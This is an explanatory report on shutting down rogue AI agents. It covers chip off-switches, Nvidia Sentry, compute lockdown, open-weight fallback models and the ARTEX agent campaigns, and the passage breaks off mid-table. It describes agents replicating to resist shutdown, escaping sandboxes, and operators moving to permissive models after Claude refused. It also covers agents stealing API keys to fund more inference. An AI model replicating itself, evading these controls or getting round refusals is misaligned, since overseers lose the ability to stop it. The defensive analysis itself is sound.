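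Companies already use many of the parts needed for an off-switch on AI chips. Security hardware on an iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, and some commercial hardware needs a licence to run. Nvidia's AI training chips come with cryptographic modules (Wired, 2024), and in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed that an Intel processor's security module could restrict the use of an AI model. These parts do not yet make a dependable off-switch, because their makers rarely designed them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to strengthen them.

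The licence has to expire by itself because nobody can rely on sending an "off" signal. As Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out, the chip may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's design would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, every one of which controls some essential operation:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
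2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

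As with a login token, the cutoff takes effect when the current licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate chips. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so one that covers two days at full speed would last 20 days at a tenth of the speed, as long as the owner kept the chip switched on. This delay makes the method better suited to a government that wants to stop a long training run than to one that needs to stop agents the same day.

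The authoriser must also know which chips to refuse. A chip in a reputable data centre would normally have a valid licence, whoever was renting it, and the cloud company could cut off that customer faster. Licences are most useful where chips have gone missing or the owner won't cooperate. However, somebody who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and somebody who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes dividing control of the keys among several parties and keeping backups in different places. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a more flexible processor on the chip that could also make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do.

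Congress is closer to requiring location tracking for chips than to requiring a licence. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would require exporters to have a mechanism for checking whether advanced chips have been illegally diverted. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that allows periodic audits instead of electronic checks, and Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move the chips beforehand. The industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told a sponsor of the bill that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking would help an authority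 find a chip, but wouldn't turn it off.

### Nvidia Sentry

Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, lets operators stop their own agents. It runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a machine's network traffic. According to Nvidia (2026), agents run on the machine's main processors and can reach the model only through the BlueField-4. The BlueField-4 is therefore a gateway built into the machine, and an agent cannot change it even after breaking out of its sandbox and taking over the main operating system.

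A proxy on the BlueField-4 decrypts every request from the agent and checks it against the operator's rules. Another component reads the machine's memory to check that the agent's software is what the operator approved. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or cut the agent off. Nvidia says this takes milliseconds, compared with up to 35 seconds for OpenAI's Control Room.

Sentry's speed helps only with violations it detects. The operator writes the rules, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that the system's value depends on how well the operator configures it and whether the monitoring identifies bad behaviour. An agent that does harm within its permissions could continue. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls the system a safety net rather than a universal off-switch. Nvidia's accompanying software, OpenShell,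 is free to download and confines agents without special hardware, but it runs on the same machine as the agent.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Machines already in use that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS operating licence | Proposed, with some parts in existing chips | Consumer graphics cards, and any data-centre chip whose owner doesn't install the new firmware |
| Petrie's security blocks | A design for future chips | All of them |
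| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | In a bill that Congress has not yet passed | Chips inside the United States, and those exported earlier unless somebody moves them on |
| Nvidia Sentry | Launched, for supported hardware | Any machine without a BlueField-4, and any whose operator doesn't want it |

CNAS proposed a quicker first step, a firmware update that would put a simple licence on chips being exported to places with a high risk of diversion. Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a firmware version for existing security hardware, though Petrie warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. Neither would reach a chip whose owner had already hidden it from the manufacturer.

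### Could governments lock down compute?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) warned that AI systems might soon copy themselves from machine to machine and adapt to attempts to stop them, and that people might then be unable to shut them down. Segerie's reasoning was partly economic. If a chip costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the agent can pay for its own upkeep and then for copies. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether governments could prevent this by stopping agents from buying compute.

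One commenter thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute. To have much effect, an agent operation has to grow, and the more copies it runs, the easier it is to find and shut down. Others added that such an operation would have to deceive the police and everyone it traded with while competing against AI companies with far more chips. On this view, a government prepared to slow AI development as a whole could surely also restrict a few rogue agents' access to compute.

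Those who thought a lockdown would be difficult pointed first to the number of chips that nobody tracks, in gaming computers as well as data centres. They argued that agents could buy compute through people who didn't know whom they were working for, split into small groups that shared no weaknesses, and move to countries that hadn't joined the controls. One commenter had rented three machines with eight H100 chips each the week before without any identity check. But these sceptics didn't expect rogue agents to get as much as 5% of the world's AI chips, and they accepted that governments could limit the agents' scale and tighten the supply over time. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about whether to aim to keep such agents few or to eliminate them.

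The two AWS intrusions of November 2025 suggest that controlling payment is not enough to control access to compute, since neither intruder paid for anything. Cryptocurrency miners were running on stolen accounts within 10 minutes. Stolen compute is a poor basis for a lasting operation, however, because the victim receives the bill and the provider looks for the same pattern across accounts. Humans ran both operations, so the cases don't show what an agent could do alone.

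Smuggling cases suggest that buyers can also get around chip controls on a larger scale. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Two months later, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If determined buyers can get that many of the world's most tightly controlled chips, a buyer who needs a few dozen will probably succeed. But these networks were well funded and supplied a large country, and the prosecutions show that purchases of that size attract attention, even if the chips are out of reach by then.

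The five failed launches in the Sysdig case suggest the opposite. While chips are scarce, a provider that turns away a doubtful customer can rent the machine to someone else, so it loses little revenue by being cautious. Scarcity would also limit the strongest models more than smaller ones. One participant in the 2024 discussion made a rough calculation that a hypothetical model of about ten trillion parameters would need 20 machines with eight data-centre chips each. An operator would have to obtain and keep all 160 chips to run a single copy, while a much smaller model can run on one machine.

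## Running without a provider

An operator who owns that one machine and has already downloaded an open-weight model can lose all model provider accounts and still have a working agent. The agent will usually perform worse, and how much worse depends largely on the length of the task.

### Why nobody can withdraw a downloaded model

An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware. The software doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer has no request to refuse and no credential to revoke. Deleting the model from a download site stops only people who haven't copied it yet. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the options a developer has "lost permanently" on release: monitoring users, banning them, improving the safeguards and withdrawing the model.

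Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards by retraining it. KILLBENCH, the benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, includes one set of agents that ran on a Qwen model that a third party had already stripped of its safety training and published.

A ban on open weights would not erase copies already on private computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban might have reduced new releases and stopped law-abiding companies from hosting the models.

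The operator still depends on power, repairs, the compute provider if the machine is rented, and the credentials for the agent's tools. Without those credentials, the factory's agent could work out which pump part to order but couldn't place the order.

Deployments also depend on updates, but losing them takes longer to have an effect. A downloaded model doesn't degrade, though improving it depends on a developer releasing a new one. The software that runs it also needs security fixes.

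Self-hosting also takes work. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of machines as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them, while 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. An operator who has just lost a provider would face the same problems with less time to solve them.

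### One card or a whole server

The first requirement is enough fast memory to hold the model. The size of the weights in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Most developers release models at 8 or 16 bits, and users often compress them to 4, which somewhat reduces quality.

The KILLBENCH agents included two that ran on models with 31 billion and 35 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the larger model needs 35 GB, so a 48 GB workstation graphics card can hold it with 13 GB left for the agent's prompt and working data. At 4 bits it needs 17.5 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The strongest open models are much larger.

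| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One consumer card |
| The larger KILLBENCH model | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One consumer or workstation card |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |
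| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | More than one server with eight H200 chips |

A consumer graphics card runs from a household socket, but a server with eight data-centre chips draws around 10 kilowatts and costs as much as a house does in many places. Most operators would therefore have to rent one.

Sources disagree on how much quality the small models give up. Mozilla compared the best open model at each size of machine on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one card scored 23 points below. But Willison (2026) had already reported in August, in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, that this small model came within a point of both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla may not have counted such a new model, or may have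 assumed a smaller card. Willison's blog also describes running the model on a laptop.

Small models have improved quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter predecessor of Qwen 3.8 matched GPT-5 at its medium setting in April, eight months after GPT-5's release. That fits an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute. In August 2025, Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models*, its list of findings, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

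### How many months behind

For operators who do have a server, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. Raschka took each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and found when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

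Counting back 177 days gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Ergo scored higher on this index than every closed model on public sale before then. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its release. Less than six months later, anyone with a large enough server could download Ergo, which nobody can withdraw.

Open models tend to lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and put it about eight months behind the American leaders, though it looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. The model scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% against 96% on hard science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which an agent rewrites a program in another programming language,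 it scored 44% against 78%. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and likewise found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 on public ones.

Artificial Analysis found the same effect when it rebuilt its main index in October, giving 60% of the weight to questions that were private or had hidden answers. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线，DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 为 FrontierCode 2.0 开源模型最高成绩* (2026), the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. That gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot released its weights a week later. The best models that people could already download scored 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can train models towards questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how an agent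 will handle unfamiliar work. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on the new index's test of command-line work.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking, the capability that worries governments most. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and its seven-month figure came from long simulated attacks.

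### Why long tasks suffer most

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is then pⁿ, so a small difference in p can have a large effect on a long task. For example, if an agent loses a hosted model with p = 0.98 and falls back on an open one with p = 0.93, its chance of finishing a 20-step task drops from about 67% to 23%. These values of p are invented for illustration.

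| Steps in the task | Finished with the hosted model | Finished with the open model | Share of tasks kept after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| 10 | 82% | 48% | 59% |
| 30 | 55% | 11% | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

Each extra step multiplies the kept share by 0.93 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.95. An agent that sorts incoming mail one message at a time would lose very little of its finished work in the switch, while an agent whose task has thirty dependent steps would lose four-fifths of it. The quality of 0.6 given earlier to deployments running their own model corresponds to a task of about ten steps, so it is too high for longer tasks and too low for shorter ones.

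*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the British and American institutes had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release, reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best American models did so in 6 and 7 of 10.

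If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 1 time in 10 would imply a success rate of 0.93 per step, and finishing 6.5 times in 10 would imply 0.987. But Kimi K3 must have found the early steps easier and the later ones harder, because at a steady 0.93 it would have completed only about 12 steps on average. Ten attempts is also a small sample. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

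AISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short hacking tasks. On the long attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

The second kind of failure happens partly because an agent's prompt grows with every step, as the harness resends the full record of the task so far. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. If a weaker model loses track as the record gets longer, its success rate per step will fall during the task and the result will be worse than the table suggests.

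Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If each model corrects half its errors, the hosted model's per-step success rate rises to 0.99 and the open model's to 0.965, and they finish 74% and 34% of the thirty-step tasks. The open model, being weaker, probably corrects a smaller share. If it corrects a quarter, it finishes 20%.

The operator can also retry failed tasks. Seven attempts with the open model in the table give a 57% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with the hosted model. Retrying is cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' prices. But retrying works only if the operator can recognise a success and a failure does no damage. A failed break-in may set off an alarm that prevents further attempts, and an ordering agent may buy the wrong pump each time it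 fails.

Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR on the length of task that models can finish half the time, and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they can take on tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). If closed models improve faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in task length. The gap also grows for an operator who gets no new model. After a year at the same pace, that operator's agent could handle tasks only about an eighth as long as a closed model could.

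### Model servers on the open internet

Nobody knows how many people run their own models, because a well-configured private server is invisible from outside. Researchers can count only the servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet. Most such counts cover servers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, which accepts requests only from its own computer unless the owner changes a setting.

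SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, and about 23,000 persistent ones produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* had counted 21,100 on a single day in September 2025, and Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) found about 25,000 in April 2026 using a different search engine, Shodan.

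Most of the apparent sharp increase in the Shodan figures probably comes from changes in what Shodan detects. Insecure Stack reports that Cisco researchers found only 1,139 with the same method in September 2025, but Censys found nearly twenty times as many that month. The other three figures are consistent with a range of 20,000 to 25,000 at any one time.

The servers are spread across homes, offices and data centres. SentinelLABS found 56% on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet connections. When it grouped the same servers differently, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom or residential networks. It couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers. Cloud companies could shut down their share if somebody told them which machines to stop. For a computer in somebody's house, there may be no company that could do this. SentinelLABS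 concluded that nobody could "turn off" the whole collection from one place.

SentinelLABS says the persistent servers often have no login check, but it does not count the unprotected ones. There must be many, because the researchers learned what the servers could do by querying them. Responses from about 48% indicated that their models could call tools. Anyone who finds an unprotected server can run work on it at its owner's expense, so criminals without their own hardware could use one as a fallback.

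These servers would be a poor fallback for a long task. Their most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, smaller than the KILLBENCH models, and 72% of the observed model files used 4-bit compression. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all old. About 5,000 servers were capable and reliable, with an average uptime of 87%. They might be enough for a criminal who wanted to write phishing messages in bulk.

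The popularity of a few models and file formats also creates a weakness unrelated to withdrawing access. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how one common format handles certain text could affect a large share of the servers at once. However, defenders can't count on finding such a flaw, and attackers could use it too.

### A temporary cutoff, or a useful loss

One view of these figures is that open models make any cutoff temporary. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful. These models can also do some dangerous work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, before users had received the fixes, at a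 cost of roughly $1,000 each. Withdrawing every closed model would not have prevented that. Each new open release also raises the minimum capability that an operator with the hardware to run it would keep after a cutoff.

On the other view, a cutoff helps a good deal even if it only makes the agents less capable, slower and fewer. AISI calls the gap between open and closed models "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed systems to strengthen their networks. A cutoff adds to this only if it forces hostile operators onto open models while defenders keep their access to closed ones. If responders withdraw the closed model from everybody, as happened with Fable 5, defenders lose the advantage too.

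Comparisons of test scores can obscure the loss of speed and scale. Suppose one card produces 400 tokens a second in total when it serves many agents at once, and each step takes 1,000 tokens. A hundred agents sharing the card would wait 250 seconds for each step, so a thirty-step task would take just over two hours. Ten thousand agents would need a hundred cards to keep that pace. A large provider could handle the same load without the operator buying any cards. An operator who lost hosted access for thousands of agents would have to run far fewer of them, or run them far more slowly, until more hardware arrived.

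Which view fits depends mostly on the agents' work. For short, repetitive jobs such as spam, the open model is nearly as good, and the operator loses mainly volume, which a few more GPUs can restore. A long intrusion into a well-defended network loses much more, because the weaker model is likely to fail at some point and each failure may alert the defenders. Responders facing such an intrusion gain most from acting soon after a new closed model appears. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, closed models had been at that level for only 64 days.

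## Replacing lost access, and the ARTEX campaigns

An operator who falls back on an open-weight model usually gets a weaker agent. A criminal can instead regain access to a hosted model, often at somebody else's expense. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Check Point, lists four ways attackers get AI: abusing commercial models, stealing credentials, running open models themselves and buying tools built for cybercrime. In autumn 2026, attackers using a free hacking agent called ARTEX combined several of these. Some left their own servers open to the internet, so investigators could see which models they used and what they did when a model refused.

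### Stolen, resold and fraudulent access

In March 2026, an attacker stole one API key from the evaluator METR, which took about three weeks to find out. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a dashboard that AI had largely written. A flaw in the dashboard silently turned off its login check and left the machine open to the internet for several days. The attacker took the key the agents were using and set up a separate way back into the machine. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models, or roughly $28,600 a day.

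The model's developer had given METR the usage for free, so there was no large bill to alert METR. The key had no spending limit, and METR had no way to set one. METR also runs large evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, so its staff were used to false alarms. When they realised the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine, stopped the machine and replaced every credential on it.

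In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. The hackers relied heavily on agents to look for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it worked out the scope of the attack, and found no sign that the hackers had reached private data.

Other thieves collect credentials in bulk with infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and login data from infected computers. Okta (2026), a company that sells login systems, examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected machines and given away on Telegram to advertise their paid subscriptions. It found 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. It also found 561 Anthropic session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and 164 of these had not expired. A thief with a valid session token can often skip the password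 and the second login check. Some of the 164 may have been useless, because companies can end a session early or refuse connections from unfamiliar addresses.

Many thieves sell stolen access instead of using it. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), by two researchers at the AI security company Pillar Security, describes an operation with three parts. Automated scanners looked for model servers and other AI services that anyone could reach. A second set of machines tested what the scanners had found, typically two to eight hours later. A marketplace then sold access to more than 30 model providers at a 40% to 60% discount. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Because these were attacks on decoys, they show how persistent the attackers were but not how many real servers or keys they obtained. The marketplace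 was still operating when Cohen and Fogel published.

Resale also explains why people compile lists of exposed models they may never use. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise told IT Brew that such a list would be valuable to brokers who sell access (*Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs*, 2026).

The trade is at least two years old. In June 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its Amazon cloud account, which gave access to Claude and other models, and recorded what happened. Attackers tried the key within minutes, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual role-play, which suggests that the thief was running a chatbot service for paying customers. Amazon spotted the leak and warned Permiso on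 the first day, but did not restrict the key until 37 days after the leak. A stolen key can therefore sit almost unused for weeks, with no unusual activity for its owner to notice.

Unlike a stolen key, a fraudulent account has no legitimate owner, so the provider can suspend it without interrupting an honest customer's software. However, only the provider is in a position to find it. Okta's earlier research linked fake sign-ups to services that sell suspiciously cheap tokens.

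| How the operator regains access | Who might notice | What a revocation does |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The account holder or the provider | Stops the thief and the owner's own software |
| Resold access | Each victim, but only for its own account | Removes one of the reseller's sources, while buyers may keep their service |
| Fraudulent account | The provider | Stops the account until the operator opens another |
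| A different provider | The new provider | Nothing, if the old provider is the one that acts |

Some criminals keep using a commercial product. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, throughout campaigns that lasted weeks. Either Anthropic did not detect the accounts in that time or the criminals replaced the ones they lost.

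### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is a harness for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in late July 2026. The operator sets a target and a goal. A planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents run security tools and use a model to interpret the results. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each operator has to find a source of inference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), it can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi.

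According to the FBI, criminal use had begun by August, but the first widely reported case came from South Korea. From late September, at least nine South Korean banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). ARTEX may not account for all nine. CrowdStrike traced one campaign in that period to an operator using ARTEX, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the number of affected organisations was unconfirmed. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The attacker got in through less prominent systems, including a service that loan brokers used to check applications and a mobile work system for bank staff.

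CrowdStrike learned how the attacker worked from folders the attacker had left open on the internet. One server ran ARTEX, and another, with a Hong Kong address, was the main base (The Paypers, *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, 2026). ARTEX got most of its decisions from DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller or another intermediary. The attacker also ran Claude Code with two models from other companies, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. If DeepSeek had blocked the account behind the ARTEX requests, it would probably have blocked the reseller, and the attacker could have found another reseller or switched to GLM. Anthropic could not have stopped the sessions that used GLM or Grok by refusing requests to Claude.

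CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public releases or maintenance, because of "misuse of the tool". Goh, reporting for Reuters, confirmed that the GitHub page was gone. The developer opposed illegal use of the software and denied responsibility for such use.

This episode gives rough values for the three parts of the delay before a cutoff takes effect. Attackers were misusing ARTEX by August. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that Censys later found the bank attacker's folders had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report. Detection therefore took weeks, and the developer's decision took a day. Propagation never finished because copies were already on other people's machines, where they work whether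 or not the developer provides updates, as Korea JoongAng Daily pointed out at the time.

### What the attackers lost and kept

The harness was the only layer of ARTEX withdrawn from all users, and withdrawing it had little visible effect. Other programmers had copied the code and were still updating it, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was available. AntiFox, built from ARTEX version 0.1.1, was used in attacks on Amazon cloud customers, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. Three companies estimated how widely ARTEX was running after the original code was withdrawn.

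| Who counted | When | Result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 5 November | 1,465 | Machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet |
| Check Point | 5 November | 1,608 | Live control panels open to the internet, out of 2,557 systems that had hosted one at some time |
| Arete | After 13 November | About 4,100 | Internet addresses that may host ARTEX |

The Censys figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026), the second from Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), and the third from a note published with Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. Arete's number is larger, which may be due to a looser test as much as to growth. Some owners use ARTEX for authorised tests, so none of the three figures is a count of attackers. About 650 of the machines Censys found were in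 two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves about 815 that look like separate deployments. But an ARTEX control panel doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, and *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports the FBI's view that the true total is probably much higher. Without a count from before 8 October, it's impossible to tell whether removing the code slowed the spread.

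Attackers kept access to models because they had several to choose from. Check Point found ten ARTEX installations with publicly readable databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese models dominated, most often DeepSeek's Flash family, and that operators had set up American models on three of the ten. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. This is only one case, but it shows that a campaign can continue after a single provider's model refuses to help.

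The FBI gave three reasons for DeepSeek's popularity with these attackers: good enough capability, low cost, and no visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. DeepSeek was therefore the provider that could disrupt the most attackers. However, it could act directly only against those using its own service, because other companies can run its open-weight models and resellers' customers don't have accounts with DeepSeek.

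Low prices also made it easy to pay for model access instead of stealing it. In one campaign that Check Point studied, two ARTEX installations worked for about two weeks to steal certificates that let people install apps on iPhones from outside Apple's store. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point estimated would cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's prices, or about $50 to $107 a day. They obtained more than 300 certificates with their passwords, though only three passed every check. At that price, an operator has little reason to steal a DeepSeek key, but might steal one for a model that costs far more.

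The machines were easier to locate. Check Point found 882 of the 1,608 live control panels in the United States, 295 in Hong Kong and 103 in China. If each of the two identical blocks in the Censys data belongs to a single company, two companies could shut down 44% of the exposed machines Censys found. They would first have to separate attackers from authorised testers. An operator who lost a server could also move ARTEX to another host, as with any harness.

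Victims could also cut off an attacker's access to their systems. Microsoft linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that compromised customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. ConnectWise took several cloud services offline, but by then the attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customer organisations, according to the FBI. The FBI also found that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A cutoff would have to take effect faster than that to prevent the break-in, though a slower one could still limit the number of victims. CrowdStrike attributed breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to Vapor Panda, another group using ARTEX, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

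### Keys that paid for more keys

Some ARTEX operators used stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. Amazon discovered this through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy servers, some of which imitate popular services for reaching language models. Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November, ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests containing their operating memory. A harness sends the model a record of the agent's work with each request, so whoever answers in the model's place can read that record.

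The records described in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* show that the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys stored in them, tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents used the pooled keys to run the inference they needed to find more keys. They were instructed to favour companies' live systems over personal projects and to grade each key by what it could reach. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026), they gave priority to gateways because one gateway may hold keys for several providers.

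Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records and warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target they listed. Check Point's findings support this caution. In the databases it read, an operator had set ARTEX agents 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, and some reported successful thefts because a service had replied "success", but the attacker's wallet stayed empty. Checking that a key answers requests is easier than confirming a theft of cryptocurrency, but the pool may still have included false entries, since the agents sent work to Amazon's decoys as if they were real services.

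It is also unclear whether the campaign stopped. Cybernews reports that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, but Moses gives that date only as the end of the period when the decoys captured requests. Amazon notified its cloud customers who might have been affected, and assessed with moderate confidence that the operators were several groups linked to China.

Revoking one key does little against a pool that refills itself. Suppose that L is the average number of days for which a stolen key works, and r is the number of new working keys that the agents find each day for every key already in the pool. Over its working life, each key pays for the theft of R others:

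R = r × L

The pool grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to tell whether an infection will spread. The numbers below are invented and assume a pool that starts with 50 keys.

| What responders do | r | L (days) | R | Change in the pool on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual revocations | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 5 more keys |
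| Revoke one extra key | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 4 more keys |
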